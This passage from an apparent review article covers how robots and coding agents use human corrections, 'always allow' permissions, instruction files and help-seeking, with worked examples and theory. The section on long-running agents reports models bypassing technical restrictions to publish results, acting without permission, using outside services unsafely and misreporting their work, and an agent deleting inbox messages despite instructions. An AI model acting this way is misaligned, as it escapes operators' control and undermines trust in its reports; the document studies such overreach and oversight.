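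One version of the arm was set to fail on 75% of its attempts and the other on 25%. People left 11% of the weaker arm's failures uncorrected, compared with 3% for the better arm. They also corrected 10% of the attempts where the better arm would have succeeded, compared with 2% for the weaker arm. On average, each person missed about five failures with the weaker arm and made about five unnecessary corrections with the better one.

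The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would trust the better arm and leave it alone. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. The rates may differ for written corrections, which people can compose after the attempt. But a robot that stores every correction will also store the unnecessary ones, and by the net-gain formula, correcting a mistake the robot doesn't make can only do harm.

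### Retraining a robot on what people told it

Kwon and colleagues' robot replays a correction but doesn't learn from it, as the researchers acknowledge. It makes the same push at the same second every time, and if somebody moves its base again, a person has to write a new sentence. A robot that learned from the correction would also behave better in situations that nobody had corrected.

One way to do this is to use people's corrections as training data. Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Yell At Your Robot*, did this with a two-armed robot controlled by two neural networks. The upper network takes in camera images and issues a short command every four seconds, such as "pick up the sponge". The lower one turns the command into movement. A person who sees a mistake can tell the robot to stop and then give another command, such as "move to the left", which temporarily replaces the upper network's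 choice. The system records the person's command together with the camera images. The researchers later retrain the upper network to issue the commands that people gave in similar scenes.

The robot had three tasks: packing three objects into a small plastic bag, preparing a bag of trail mix and wiping candies off a plate. Each evaluation consisted of 20 attempts. While a person was correcting the robot, its success rates at the various stages of the tasks were 15 to 50 percentage points higher than before. After retraining, they were 15 to 45 points higher without anyone speaking to it. The first result shows only that the robot does better while someone keeps helping, but the second shows that it needed less help, because it had begun to give itself commands such as "open the gripper wider" before trying again.

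The robot still needed a lot of help, though. Before retraining, it never managed to pack all three objects. Retraining added 20 to 45 percentage points at each stage of that task, so the robot still failed to finish on more than half of its attempts. It did not do much better with live corrections, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the lower network's limited skill. A correction such as "move left" doesn't help if the robot then moves too far.

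The improvement also took far more than one correction. The retraining data contained 2,028 correction segments for packing the bag, 292 for the trail mix and 348 for the plate. The bag corrections used only 120 different commands, so each command appeared about 17 times on average. This repetition was useful because the network had to learn when to use each command as well as the command itself. The robot also depended on much more extensive earlier training, including 1,170 demonstrations of packing the bag. The researchers tested it on the same three tasks, so the results don't show whether the corrections would help with a new one.

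### Storing corrections and looking them up

A robot can use a correction much sooner if it stores the correction as text and looks it up when it gets a similar task. Zha, Cui and colleagues (2023) built such a system around the language model GPT-4 in *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections*. In their example, a robot arm has to put scissors in a closed drawer and starts by picking up the scissors. A person tells it to open the drawer first. GPT-4 infers a more general rule from this correction, that the robot can hold only one thing at a time, and stores it for future plans.

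The system also stores physical details, such as how to grip a particular drawer. To decide which details to reuse, it compares the wording of the tasks and the appearance of the objects. Wording alone is not enough because "open the drawer" could refer to a drawer with a knob or one with a horizontal handle, which need different grips.

Zha and colleagues counted the corrections people still had to give, which shows more directly than a success rate whether advice saves work. After correcting the robot on one task, they gave it a related one. For example, a robot had to clean a table after learning, while putting scissors away, that its user wanted stationery in the white drawer. They compared the system with a version that stored whole plans without extracting general rules from them.

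| What the advice concerned | Corrections on the new task, with general rules | Corrections on the new task, with stored plans only |
|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences | 0.5 | 1 |
| What the robot or task allows | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Common sense | 0 | 1.5 |
| The surroundings | 0.5 | 1.5 |

In the common-sense tasks, the earlier advice made further help unnecessary, and in the other tasks it at least halved the number of corrections needed. Each scenario had only three trials. In separate tests of physical skills, such as opening drawers and hanging up cups, three of the researchers gave the corrections, with one person giving all of them within each task. Corrections from a mix of strangers would probably have been less consistent.

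Christie, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills*, did collect corrections from a mix of people. Twenty participants watched a simulated arm attempt 20 tasks and gave 224 corrections in total. Their system, MEMO, stores each correction under the action and the objects involved. When the arm faces a new step, the system scores every stored entry by

(λ<sub>1</sub> × similarity of actions + λ<sub>2</sub> × similarity of objects) / (λ<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub>),

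and gives the best matches to a language model, which writes the code for the movement.

Suppose the arm has to open a cabinet door and has two stored entries. One is about opening a toaster door, with similarities of 1 for the action and 0.6 for the object. The other is about wiping a cabinet door, with similarities of 0.1 and 1. If the two weights are equal, the entries score 0.8 and 0.55, so the system retrieves the advice about opening. If the object weight is three times the action weight, the scores are 0.7 and 0.775, so the system retrieves the advice about wiping.

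Because irrelevant advice can be worse than none, Christie and colleagues have a language model regularly condense related entries, so that fifty remarks about doors might become a few general ones. They tested the system on five new tasks in simulation. It succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 42% when it used the same corrections without condensing them, and about 30% at the start of the study, when it had no stored corrections. When the arm had to pour from a can, condensing raised its success rate from 40% to 100% by removing entries unrelated to pouring. Nobody helped or corrected the arm during the test, so these results show real progress toward independence.

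In the later test, which measured something else, a real arm attempted each task five times, and people could correct it up to five times per attempt. The researchers compared MEMO with their own version of Zha and colleagues' system, which had the same 224 corrections.

| New task | MEMO: success | MEMO: corrections per attempt | Version of Zha and colleagues' system: success | Version of Zha and colleagues' system: corrections per attempt |
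|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place the apple on the table | 100% | 0.2 | 80% | 1.4 |
| Pour the can | 100% | 0.2 | 60% | 1.8 |
| Close the bottle | 100% | 1.0 | 80% | 2.2 |
| Empty the cabinet | 80% | 2.8 | 60% | 3.8 |
| Put the food in the oven | 60% | 3.4 | 20% | 4.6 |

MEMO therefore reached its overall success rate of 88% with help, averaging 1.52 corrections per attempt. On each of the first two tasks, the arm needed only one correction in five attempts, so it did the other four alone. With the oven, it needed more than three corrections per attempt and still failed twice. The real-arm test also didn't include a version of MEMO without stored advice, so it can't show how many corrections the 224 earlier ones saved.

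Corrections seem to have saved some work on the original 20 tasks. The first pass took 13 half-hour sessions, the second four and the third three.

If nobody corrects a step, MEMO stores the code for that step as an example of success. When it condenses its entries, it discards advice that conflicts with those examples. If people overlook failures as often as they did in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, some of the stored examples will be mistakes, and MEMO may discard correct advice because of them.

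### Changing what the robot pays attention to

A correction can also change which features a robot uses to compare possible paths. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system for robots that score each path by adding up weighted features, such as its length or how close it comes to a laptop. The robot learns the weights from demonstrations. FLEX uses a language model to edit the list of features after each correction. It can add a missing feature, broaden one that is too narrow, or remove one that doesn't matter.

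Suppose a robot carrying coffee can take a 10-second path that passes over a laptop for 2 seconds, or a 13-second path that avoids it. Each second of travel adds 1 penalty point, and each second over a laptop adds another 4. The short path totals 18 points and the long one 13, so the robot goes around. If a phone replaces the laptop, the short path totals only 10, and the robot carries the coffee over the phone. If FLEX has generalized "laptop" to "electronics", the short path totals 18 and the robot goes around the phone, even though no one has mentioned phones.

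The researchers first tested FLEX in a simple grid world, where a score of 1 means the best possible behavior and 0 the worst. FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1 in seven scenarios that required different edits. An earlier system that could only add features scored 1 when adding features was enough, but 0.59 when the correction required a generalization.

They then gave a simulated arm sequences of five corrections and changed the objects after each one. The arm had to keep coffee away from electronics, a candle away from flammable objects, or a bowling ball away from fragile ones. After each correction, they tested the arm on all five arrangements, including those still to come. FLEX learned the intended preference after one or two corrections and still did well on the later arrangements. The competing systems got worse as corrections accumulated, partly because they kept features that no longer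 mattered.

This is good evidence that one or two sentences can cover cases nobody mentioned, although the robot also learned from demonstrations. This generalization depends on the language model's common-sense assumptions. FLEX can guess that someone who protects a laptop from coffee would also protect a phone, but it does poorly with personal or unusual preferences. It also ignores differences of degree, so "stay even further away from the laptop" would have no effect on the weight. In 105 separate tests of each type of edit, the language model got 8.6% of additions, 5.7% of generalizations and 3.8% of removals wrong. If those errors are independent, about one correction in six would lead to at least one wrong edit.

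Twelve people also typed their own corrections to a simulated arm, over five stages with each of three systems. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the other two for understanding what they wanted. The researchers later combined these corrections with expert demonstrations on a physical arm, and FLEX learned the intended preference by the end of the sequence. Because the researchers asked for feedback at each stage, the study couldn't show when people would have stopped correcting the robot. FLEX got the highest average rating for ease of use, which included a question about whether the robot had needed only minimal corrections, but the difference from the other systems was not statistically significant.

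People may also stop correcting a robot too early. In the fourth stage of the coffee sequence, a phone lies so close to the laptop that a robot avoiding the laptop also avoids the phone. The sample response for that stage is "Good, don't spill on my laptop", and a robot that treats only the laptop as relevant has done nothing visibly wrong. In the fifth stage the laptop is gone, and the same robot carries the coffee over the phone.

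## Standing permissions and instructions for software agents

A person who tells a robot to keep coffee away from electronics gives it knowledge, but software agents often stop because they need permission for a step they have already chosen. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model connected to tools that edit files, run commands and fetch web pages. Its operator, usually a software developer, describes a task, and the agent carries it out one action at a time.

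The agent can ask for help in two ways. The software around the model can hold back an action until the operator approves it, which Claude Code does by default. Or the model can ask the operator a question, such as which of two databases they meant.

Either kind of answer can be kept as advice or as a lasting permission. An "always allow" rule stores a permission. An instruction file, usually called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, holds written advice that the agent loads at the start of each session. Some agents also keep memories between sessions. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, identifies five that do and five that don't. In two of the agents, Cline and Gemini CLI, the language model writes lasting instructions for itself.

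### One request, answered once or always

An agent setting up a project may ask to run the command "python3 setup.py". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of incident reports, uses this command as an example of a request that looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains. An operator who chooses "allow once" lets the current version of the script run, and can read the file first to see what it does.

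"Allow always" covers more, depending on what the agent's software stores.

| What the rule matches | What it lets through later |
|---|---|
| This exact command | The same script, whatever it contains by then |
| Any command that starts with "python3" | Any Python program on the computer |
| The tool that runs commands | Any command, including one that deletes files |

Even the narrowest of these rules approves the script by name, whatever it contains. If the agent may also edit files without asking, it can rewrite the script and then run it, so the two permissions together let it run any Python code. The rule can also remain in force after the circumstances in which the operator agreed to it have changed. A script that could only affect a test project in March may by June be running on a computer that also holds the password to a customer database.

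A request may also result from someone else's instructions. Software blogger Simon Willison worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. If those instructions lead to a command the operator has already allowed, the operator sees no request for approval.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) calls "always allow" the most common way for products to reduce approval requests. It also calls it the worst for long-term security, because each click expands what the agent may do. Gated exploration also adds permissions without removing any, but each permission covers a single action in a particular state.

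Software can offer narrower permissions too. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested Conleash, a system whose "always allow" applies only within a stated boundary. The 16 participants chose this option 46.3% of the time, 3.5 times as often as an unlimited "always allow" for a whole tool. They granted more lasting permissions, but each covered less. This small study suggests that some people who keep choosing "allow once" would give a lasting answer if they could limit it.

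### Knowledge and authority

Instructions add to what a software agent knows, and permissions add to what it may do without asking. An agent that reads "The tests need the database running" in its instruction file knows what to do when the tests fail, but may still have to ask before it starts the database. An agent with permission to run any database command doesn't have to ask, but it won't learn from that permission which database holds live customer records, so it could delete the wrong ones.

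Permissions and instructions also take effect differently. The software around the model enforces a permission rule, so a forbidden command doesn't run even if the model tries it. An instruction worded as a limit on authority, such as "ask before deleting anything", works only if the model follows it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

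For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what its user intended, and that users be able to reject either a single action or a whole approach. An operator who refuses to let an agent delete a folder may mean "not that folder" or "don't solve the problem by deleting things". The operator can turn the refusal into advice by adding a reason. Without one, the refusal is ambiguous, and the agent may try another command that has the same effect.

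### How often people approve or interrupt

The largest set of usage data comes from Anthropic, the developer of Claude Code. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

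Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise, from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who dislike delegating may stop using the product before their 750th session, so those who remain may have been more willing to delegate from the start. Experienced users can also interrupt more often per turn but less often per action. If a new user's turns contain 5 actions and an experienced user's contain 20, the new user interrupts once per 100 actions and the experienced user once per 222.

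Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is better evidence of greater independence because it includes the success rate. But it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from advice or permissions, since the models, the product and the tasks could also have changed.

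Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. A competence-aware system could infer from so many approvals that it no longer needs to ask. Salerno and colleagues warn against this inference because repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

Other independent studies support the warning. In *Options, Not Clicks*, 13 of the 16 participants used "always allow" simply to dismiss requests, and only three read requests carefully. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 incidents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make the effects clear. Because the collection includes only incidents, it can't show how often automatic approval does harm.

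Yan's experiment compared three ways of giving permission. All 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised the same simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, and another left the review to a model. The third set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

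The standing rules blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than individual approval and 14.5 points less than automated review. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, 133 did so because someone approved them at the time, not because of blanket permission. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why people with standing rules approved more of these actions.

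The rules didn't save much work either. The average number of requests fell from 18 to 10.9, but five of the 18 actions were outside the four categories and ran automatically, so the participants' own choices removed only about two requests per person. Total intervention time was not reliably lower once Yan included the time spent setting the rules.

Willison thinks that automated review is better than constantly asking people for approval, although by the figures he discusses, it would have let the action through in 11% of cases. In Yan's experiment, individual approval blocked slightly more overreach than automated review. But participants answered only 18 requests, while *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes users who face hundreds in a session. Individual approval may therefore work better in a short experiment than over a full working day.

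### When agents ask questions

Anthropic's data also cover the questions that Claude Code asks by itself. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reasons for stopping were:

- to offer a choice between approaches (35%);
- to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%);
- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%);
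- to request missing credentials or access (12%);
- to get approval or confirmation (11%).

Giving the agent more authority could prevent at most the 23% of stops that were for access or approval. Stored knowledge might prevent some of the others. For example, if an instruction file lists the team's preferred library, the agent doesn't have to ask the operator which one to use. Stored knowledge might also prevent some interruptions by people, since 32% of those supplied missing technical context or corrections. Claude itself classified all these reasons, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

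Researchers have begun to test how software agents ask for missing information. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses 700 software tasks with incomplete descriptions and lets an agent question a simulated user before starting work. The study measures which kinds of information improve the agent's results. It also finds that extra questions can waste the user's effort and bring in irrelevant material that cancels out the benefit. *ClarEval* (2026) tests eleven agents, giving credit for identifying missing requirements and penalizing redundant questions.

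*SWE-Clar* (2026) scores an agent's understanding separately from the software it builds. The agent questions a simulated client who has the complete requirements, then builds the software. One score is based on the agent's answers to questions about the requirements, and the other on tests of the software. If an agent does well on the first and badly on the second, more advice is unlikely to help. The simulated client answers every question without getting tired, so the design leaves out much of the burden that questions place on a person.

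The best evidence that stored text can replace questions comes from an experiment with a different purpose. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 coding tasks in a mode where nobody could reply. The model returned a clarifying question instead of code in 20 of 50 attempts without an instruction file, but in only 18 of 100 with one. Besides the instruction under test, the files contained general information about the project, which may have made some questions unnecessary. The agent may also have guessed more often, so the drop in questions doesn't prove that it understood the task better.

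### Whether agents follow stored instructions

In McMillan's main experiment, the file gave Claude Code a deliberately simple instruction, to begin every function (a named block of code) with a short marker comment. Across 1,650 sessions, no model added the marker without the file. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the marker to roughly 60% to 68% of functions in the main comparisons. Varying the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, moving the instruction within the file, or adding a second file with a contrary instruction had no detectable effect.

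The amount of code the agent had already written did matter. On average, the odds of adding the marker fell by 5.6% with each further function. An agent that starts with an 80% chance of adding it (odds of 4 to 1) has a chance of about 69% ten functions later (4 × 0.944¹⁰ ≈ 2.25 to 1).

The tasks behind that average differed widely. One showed no steady decline. In another, building an analytics page, the marker appeared on 98% of the early functions in one type of file, 66% of the middle ones and 14% of the late ones. McMillan noticed the decline during the analysis and had not planned to test for it, so it needs independent confirmation. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a similar problem that developers saw in their own agent. In sessions with more than 15 tool calls, it consistently lost track of instructions such as "always run tests", so they inserted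 short reminders when each one became relevant.

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) studied real projects instead of assigned tasks. They collected instruction files from 268 projects, along with 6,541 sets of code changes that agents had made. A language model wrote small programs to check whether the changes followed the instructions. Of the 2,053 instructions that the researchers could check, agents always followed 54.4%, never followed 37.3%, and sometimes followed 8.3%.

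These figures are rough. About a quarter of the instructions applied to only one set of changes, so the result had to be "always" or "never". But the split remained among instructions that applied to at least five sets. A more serious problem is that the researchers inspected 94 checking programs and found only 67 correct. Some of the rest were too strict and others too lenient. Even if the same share, 29%, of all the programs were faulty and each wrongly recorded "never", agents would still have completely ignored about 8% or 9% of the instructions.

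Seeing an agent follow one stored instruction is therefore weak evidence that it will follow another. The study also couldn't cover instructions that leave no trace in the code, such as "run the style checker before you finish". Voria and colleagues recommend automated checks alongside the written instructions. For some instructions, a check can reject any change that violates them, making them as binding as permission rules.

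Reliable obedience causes trouble when an instruction is out of date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example "Use print() for progress messages", which is worded as a command but describes the code as it was at the time. If the team later changes its method, the agent may follow the old line instead of the current code. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) argues that these files grow because people forget why a rule exists and so don't dare to delete it. In its experiments, storing the reason with each rule reduced the number of instructions and improved compliance. For example, a maintainer who reads "Use port 8081 because the old payment service occupies 8080" can delete the rule once that service no longer uses port 8080.

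### Long-running agents that exceed their instructions

An agent that ignores an instruction to ask for permission can appear more autonomous than one that follows it. Suppose an operator lets an agent work alone but tells it to ask before changing anything outside the project, and 20 tasks a month require such a change. An agent that always follows the instruction asks 20 times, while one that follows it 60% of the time asks 12 times and makes eight unauthorized changes. The second agent's log contains 40% fewer interventions, but those eight tasks don't count as successes if the goal was to do the work within the rules.

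OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case from the limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model was trying to improve its result on a public benchmark, and its instructions were to share the results only on the company's internal messaging system. The benchmark's own instructions asked participants to publish their results, and the model followed those instead, bypassing technical restrictions to do so. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions.

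OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. This fits McMillan's result, though the company gives no figures. In the publication case, the model had two conflicting instructions and got past a barrier to carry out one of them, so forgetting alone doesn't explain what it did. Approving actions individually may not prevent such cases. OpenAI points out that a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to a result nobody would approve, and standing permissions have the same weakness.

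OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work and alert the user. OpenAI then restored limited access and, in its own assessment of these safeguards, reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

Similar problems stopped a public release in September. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without human help. But it would go ahead without asking permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools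 and services even when that might be unsafe. It also wasn't always honest about what it had done. An operator who relied on the agent's own reports could therefore miss some of the times it exceeded its instructions.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", by which she meant giving up too easily when a task gets difficult. Standing advice could help set that balance for a particular job. An operator might write "install any package you need, but don't contact outside services", which would save the agent from asking many questions about packages. If the model sometimes contacts outside services anyway, the operator has to keep watching it or block the connection, so the instruction saves much less work.

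## When advice is safe to apply to new cases

Stored advice can do harm even if the system follows it exactly. Suppose a delivery robot stops at the crossing by the library while a car approaches from 80 meters away. It asks its operator whether to cross, and the operator says yes. The next day the nearest car is 75 meters away, and the robot crosses without asking. The argument that this is safe has five premises:

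1. *Recognition*: the robot notices when it needs help.
2. *Correct advice*: the operator was right the first time.
3. *Relevant similarity*: the new case is like the old one in every way that matters.
4. *Unchanged conditions*: nothing that the answer depended on has changed since.
5. *Recoverable errors*: if the robot still makes a mistake, someone can put it right.

Recoverability matters because the other premises are never certain. If each of the other four holds independently in 99% of cases, all four hold in about 96%. On about one crossing in 25, the robot would then rely on advice that might not fit.

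### Recognizing when to ask

If the road is icy the next day, a robot that detects the ice can ask again. A robot that compares only the distance of the nearest car will find a close match and cross without asking, so the operator has no chance to correct it.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh et al., 2024) studied this problem in CoinRun, a simple video game. During training, the coin the agent had to collect was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. Asking a supervisor for help consistently improved the results, but agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after making a mistake. The internal state did not seem to represent the coin at all, so it did not show that the coin had moved.

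Later experiments had the same difficulty. Plaut reports in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that some sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random. The two best methods were simple rules: ask when no action stands out as best, or ask with a fixed probability at every step. The second rule works because an agent that has missed the coin spends longer in the level and so has more chances to ask. This rule would help little if reaching the wrong goal did immediate harm.

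A designer can respond by making the system ask whenever it is uncertain, though it will then ask some unnecessary questions. Plaut describes a test of such caution with 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks. An added instruction told the models to quit in certain situations, such as when they couldn't rule out negative consequences. This raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered their helpfulness by only 0.03. The test didn't compare the instruction with a general reminder to be safe, which might have produced some of the same gain. The instruction also works only for risks that the model detects, so it wouldn't make a robot without an ice sensor ask about ice.

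Another difficulty is that new systems may have had no contact with their operators during training. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark in which an agent must decide when to call an expert it has never worked with.

### Operators who are out of practice or inattentive

Suppose a parked van hides a second car from the robot's camera, and the operator, unaware of that car, says yes to crossing. The mistake endangers the robot once, but if the robot stores the answer, it may repeat the mistake at every similar crossing.

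Operators of reliable systems get little practice. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants, with examples from aircraft. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched an automated process for a long time may handle it like a beginner when it fails. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who must act at once can't. Even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

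Retained advice could make this worse. If it cuts a robot's calls from 50 to 5 per 1,000 trips, the operator gets a tenth of the practice, and the five remaining calls are probably the difficult ones.

Two recent studies of colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera, have conflicting results on whether doctors' skills decline after they start using artificial intelligence. The software marks possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors. In the three months before they had the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in examinations they did without it. The study was not randomized, so differences between the patients or the seasons could explain part of the drop.

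*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used similar software. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant, though three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. In both studies the doctors kept examining patients themselves, so they had far more practice than an operator who answers a few calls a week.

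Attention can fail without any loss of skill. Parasuraman and Riley call overreliance on automation "misuse", which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users of software agents have to pursue their own goal while overseeing the agent, and that they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

In Yan's experiment, people who judged every action separately approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. People who had set standing rules approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about under their rules. The two groups saw different selections of requests, so the rules may not have caused the difference. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind also anticipates attacks that induce approval fatigue in reviewers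 or show them harmless-looking summaries.

These findings count against routine approvals at least as much as against stored advice. An operator who answers the same question 500 times will probably stop reading it, while one who answers it once for all 500 occasions has time to spend ten minutes on it and ask a colleague to check. If each of them is wrong 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, both are wrong only 0.25% of the time. Their errors are not independent if both look at the same camera image, because the van hides the second car from both of them.

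Bainbridge suggested that operators keep in practice by taking manual control for a short period in every shift or by training on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she recommended teaching general strategies instead of specific responses. On the campus, operators could practice by steering a robot by hand for a few minutes a day, including at crossings where it needs no help.

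### How small risks accumulate

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give a mathematical account of when an agent can apply old answers to new cases. By catastrophe they mean any irreparable harm, from a serious medical error to a vehicle crash. At each step t, the agent faces a situation x<sub>t</sub>. It either chooses an action y<sub>t</sub> itself or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff μ<sub>t</sub>(x<sub>t</sub>, y<sub>t</sub>) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, provided that none has happened before. The aim is to maximize the product of the payoffs over all T steps,

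μ<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>, y<sub>1</sub>) × μ<sub>2</sub>(x<sub>2</sub>, y<sub>2</sub>) × … × μ<sub>T</sub>(x<sub>T</sub>, y<sub>T</sub>),

which is the chance of getting through the whole period without a catastrophe. Most theories of learning add payoffs up, so good results later can make up for a bad one. In a product they can't, because a single zero makes the whole product zero.

Suppose the robot loses 0.01 at every crossing, which leaves a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe each time. Its chance of surviving 100 crossings is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. Yet an operator who watched only the first 20 crossings would have about an 82% chance of seeing no catastrophe.

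To connect old answers with new cases, Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that the mentor's answer in one situation is nearly as good in a sufficiently similar one. If m(x) is the action the mentor would take in situation x, then for any two situations x and x′,

|μ<sub>t</sub>(x, m(x)) − μ<sub>t</sub>(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖.

The left side compares doing what the mentor would do in the new situation x with repeating, in x, what the mentor did in the old situation x′. The right side is the distance between the two situations multiplied by a constant L, which limits how quickly an answer can lose value as situations become less alike.

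Suppose that only the distance of the nearest car matters, and that L is 0.001 per meter. If the robot reuses an answer given for a car at 80 meters, its loss is at most 0.005 when the car is at 75 meters and at most 0.01 when it is at 70. The actual loss is zero if the operator would also have said yes at 70 meters. But the more often the robot reuses the answer, the closer the new cases may need to be to the original. If the loss is 0.01 each time, a robot that relies on the answer 1,000 times will almost certainly have an accident. To keep the total risk over 1,000 crossings near 1%, the loss at each must be about 0.00001, and the formula guarantees this only if the car is within one centimeter of the original distance.

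The assumption also fails if the robot measures similarity in the wrong way. A later paper by Plaut's group gives the example of a 3-millimeter and a 3.1-millimeter spot on an X-ray, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. But if the risk jumped above 3 millimeters, a measure that used only size would wrongly treat the two as alike. According to the paper, a better description of the spots would place them far apart. The assumption would then hold, but someone would still have to find out that 3 millimeters is the limit that matters.

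In other cases the robot can't answer the question from its experience. Plaut imagines a coffee-making robot whose work surface was always clear during training. One day there is a vase on it. Nothing in the robot's training shows whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or unimportant, so it needs new information, for example from a person.

### Why some problems need constant questions

Local generalization alone does not make it safe to ask for advice less often. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the fraction of steps on which an agent asks approaches zero as the number of steps increases, then in the worst case the agent becomes nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even with a mentor who would always avoid one.

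The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly risky, especially in the middle of the section. Which action is safe varies without any pattern, so the agent learns nothing about the next section from an answer in the current one. A delivery robot would face a similar problem in an endless corridor of offices where every occupant had a different rule about entering.

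Suppose there are a million steps and 10,000 equal sections, with L equal to 1 and situations spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the proof's construction, a wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. If the agent asks 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections remain unexplored. It guesses wrong in about half of those, affecting about 450,000 steps. Its chance of getting through them all is roughly e<sup>−11.25</sup>, or 1 in 77,000, even though no single mistake carries more than a 1 in 20,000 risk.

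The agent could solve this example by asking once in each of the 10,000 sections. But if questions make up a shrinking share of the steps, the worst case can contain many more sections than the agent has questions.

### When questions can become rarer

An agent can apply advice to new cases more safely if the mentor's answers follow a pattern that the agent can learn. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent knows a class of possible rules that includes the mentor's, but does not know which one the mentor follows. They consider two measures of how hard a class is to learn.

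The *VC dimension* of a class of rules is the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains a rule for every possible combination of answers. For example, consider the rules "cross if the nearest car is at least d meters away", where d can be any distance. For a single distance, some rule gives "cross" and another gives "wait". But for any two distances, such as 60 and 80 meters, no rule gives "cross" at the shorter one and "wait" at the longer one, so the VC dimension is 1. A class that allows every conceivable pattern of answers has an infinite VC dimension.

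*Littlestone dimension* is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on even the best learner by choosing each new case in response to what happened before. For the crossing rules, it is infinite if distances can be arbitrarily precise, because the opponent can always pick a distance between the longest known "wait" and the shortest known "cross".

The positive result requires either a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension and smoothness. Smoothness means that no narrow range of situations can be too much more likely than it would be if all situations were equally likely. The crossing rules meet the second requirement if the distances in traffic are reasonably spread out rather than always being the hardest one.

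The algorithm then works as follows:

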